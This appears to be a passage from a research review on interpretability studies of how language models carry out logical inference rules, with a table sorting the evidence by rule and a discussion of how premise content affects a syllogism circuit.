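The table sorts the evidence by rule. An entry in the middle column means researchers intervened on a model while it did a task the rule applies to, not that they found the rule in the model.

| Rule | Causal intervention | Behavior or inspection only |
|---|---|---|
| And-introduction | Hong and colleagues (Gemma-2-27B only) | Hsiao and Dutta |
| And-elimination | – | Hsiao and Dutta |
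| Or-introduction | Hong and colleagues | Hsiao and Dutta |
| Or-elimination | – | Hsiao and Dutta; Wang and Shi (disjunctive syllogism) |
| If-introduction | – | Maltoni and Ferrara (attention patterns) |
| If-elimination | Hong and colleagues; Thavarasa and Sukumar; Chauhan and colleagues | Hsiao and Dutta; Wang and Shi |
| Not-introduction | – | Hsiao and Dutta (proof by contradiction); Wang and Shi (modus tollens) |
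| Not-elimination | – | Hsiao and Dutta (as a step in proof by contradiction) |
| Double negation elimination | Chen and colleagues (as a truth function) | Wang and Shi (as a step in modus tollens) |

None of these studies intervenes on a model that is using or-elimination, if-introduction or not-introduction, the rules that discharge an assumption. The BERT experiment comes closest for negation, but the algorithm it tests involves no assumption to discharge. A causal test would need a model that can do such proofs reliably, and most of the models in the circuit studies are small. Written proofs would make the test easier because researchers could patch at the points in the text where the assumption is made and discharged.

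### Content and form

A rule of logic depends only on the form of the premises, so a component that implements one should work the same way whatever the words mean. Most of the circuit studies can't test this because they use letters instead of meaningful words.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on arguments with words in place of letters. Some premises were true, such as "All men are humans", and others were false, such as "All people are blond". Removing the circuit lowered performance in both cases, but the circuit alone recovered most of the model's performance only when the premises were true. The researchers also changed the subject of the argument, such as "pilots", which should make no difference to the choice between "blond" and "people". This change had no effect on average in arguments with letters, but with words it lowered the right answer's lead by 0.66 logits, though the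 effect varied greatly between examples.

Content effects like these are compatible with a rule-like component, because one component can follow the argument's form exactly while others add ordinary knowledge. If the rule adds 2 to the lead of "blond" and ordinary knowledge subtracts 3, the model gives the wrong answer even though the rule was applied correctly. Wang and Shi cite earlier work that found similar content effects in people and language models.

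The circuit is necessary for every kind of content, which supports this reply. But the reply fits less well with the circuit being insufficient when the premises are false. If the other heads only interfered, switching them off should have helped. Instead, the circuit did worse without them, so they must contribute something necessary when the premises are false. This may just be the meanings of the words, but until someone identifies it, we can't treat the circuit as a complete rule with beliefs added on top.

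In the if-then experiments, the truth value of the condition played the same role for numbers and letters and in six languages, but the direction that selected the answer worked for only one pair of words. Newer and larger models may be less sensitive to a problem's content. Qwen2.5-1.5B preferred the right ending for 99% of syllogisms with true premises and 90% of those with false ones, compared with 81% and 70% for Llama-3.2-1B.

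The reply must be falsifiable, since otherwise any error could count as interference. To test it, researchers could measure how much the suppressing head itself adds to the score of "people" in many arguments of the same form. If the head implements a rule, that amount should stay about the same whether the premises are true or false, even when the model's final answer changes.
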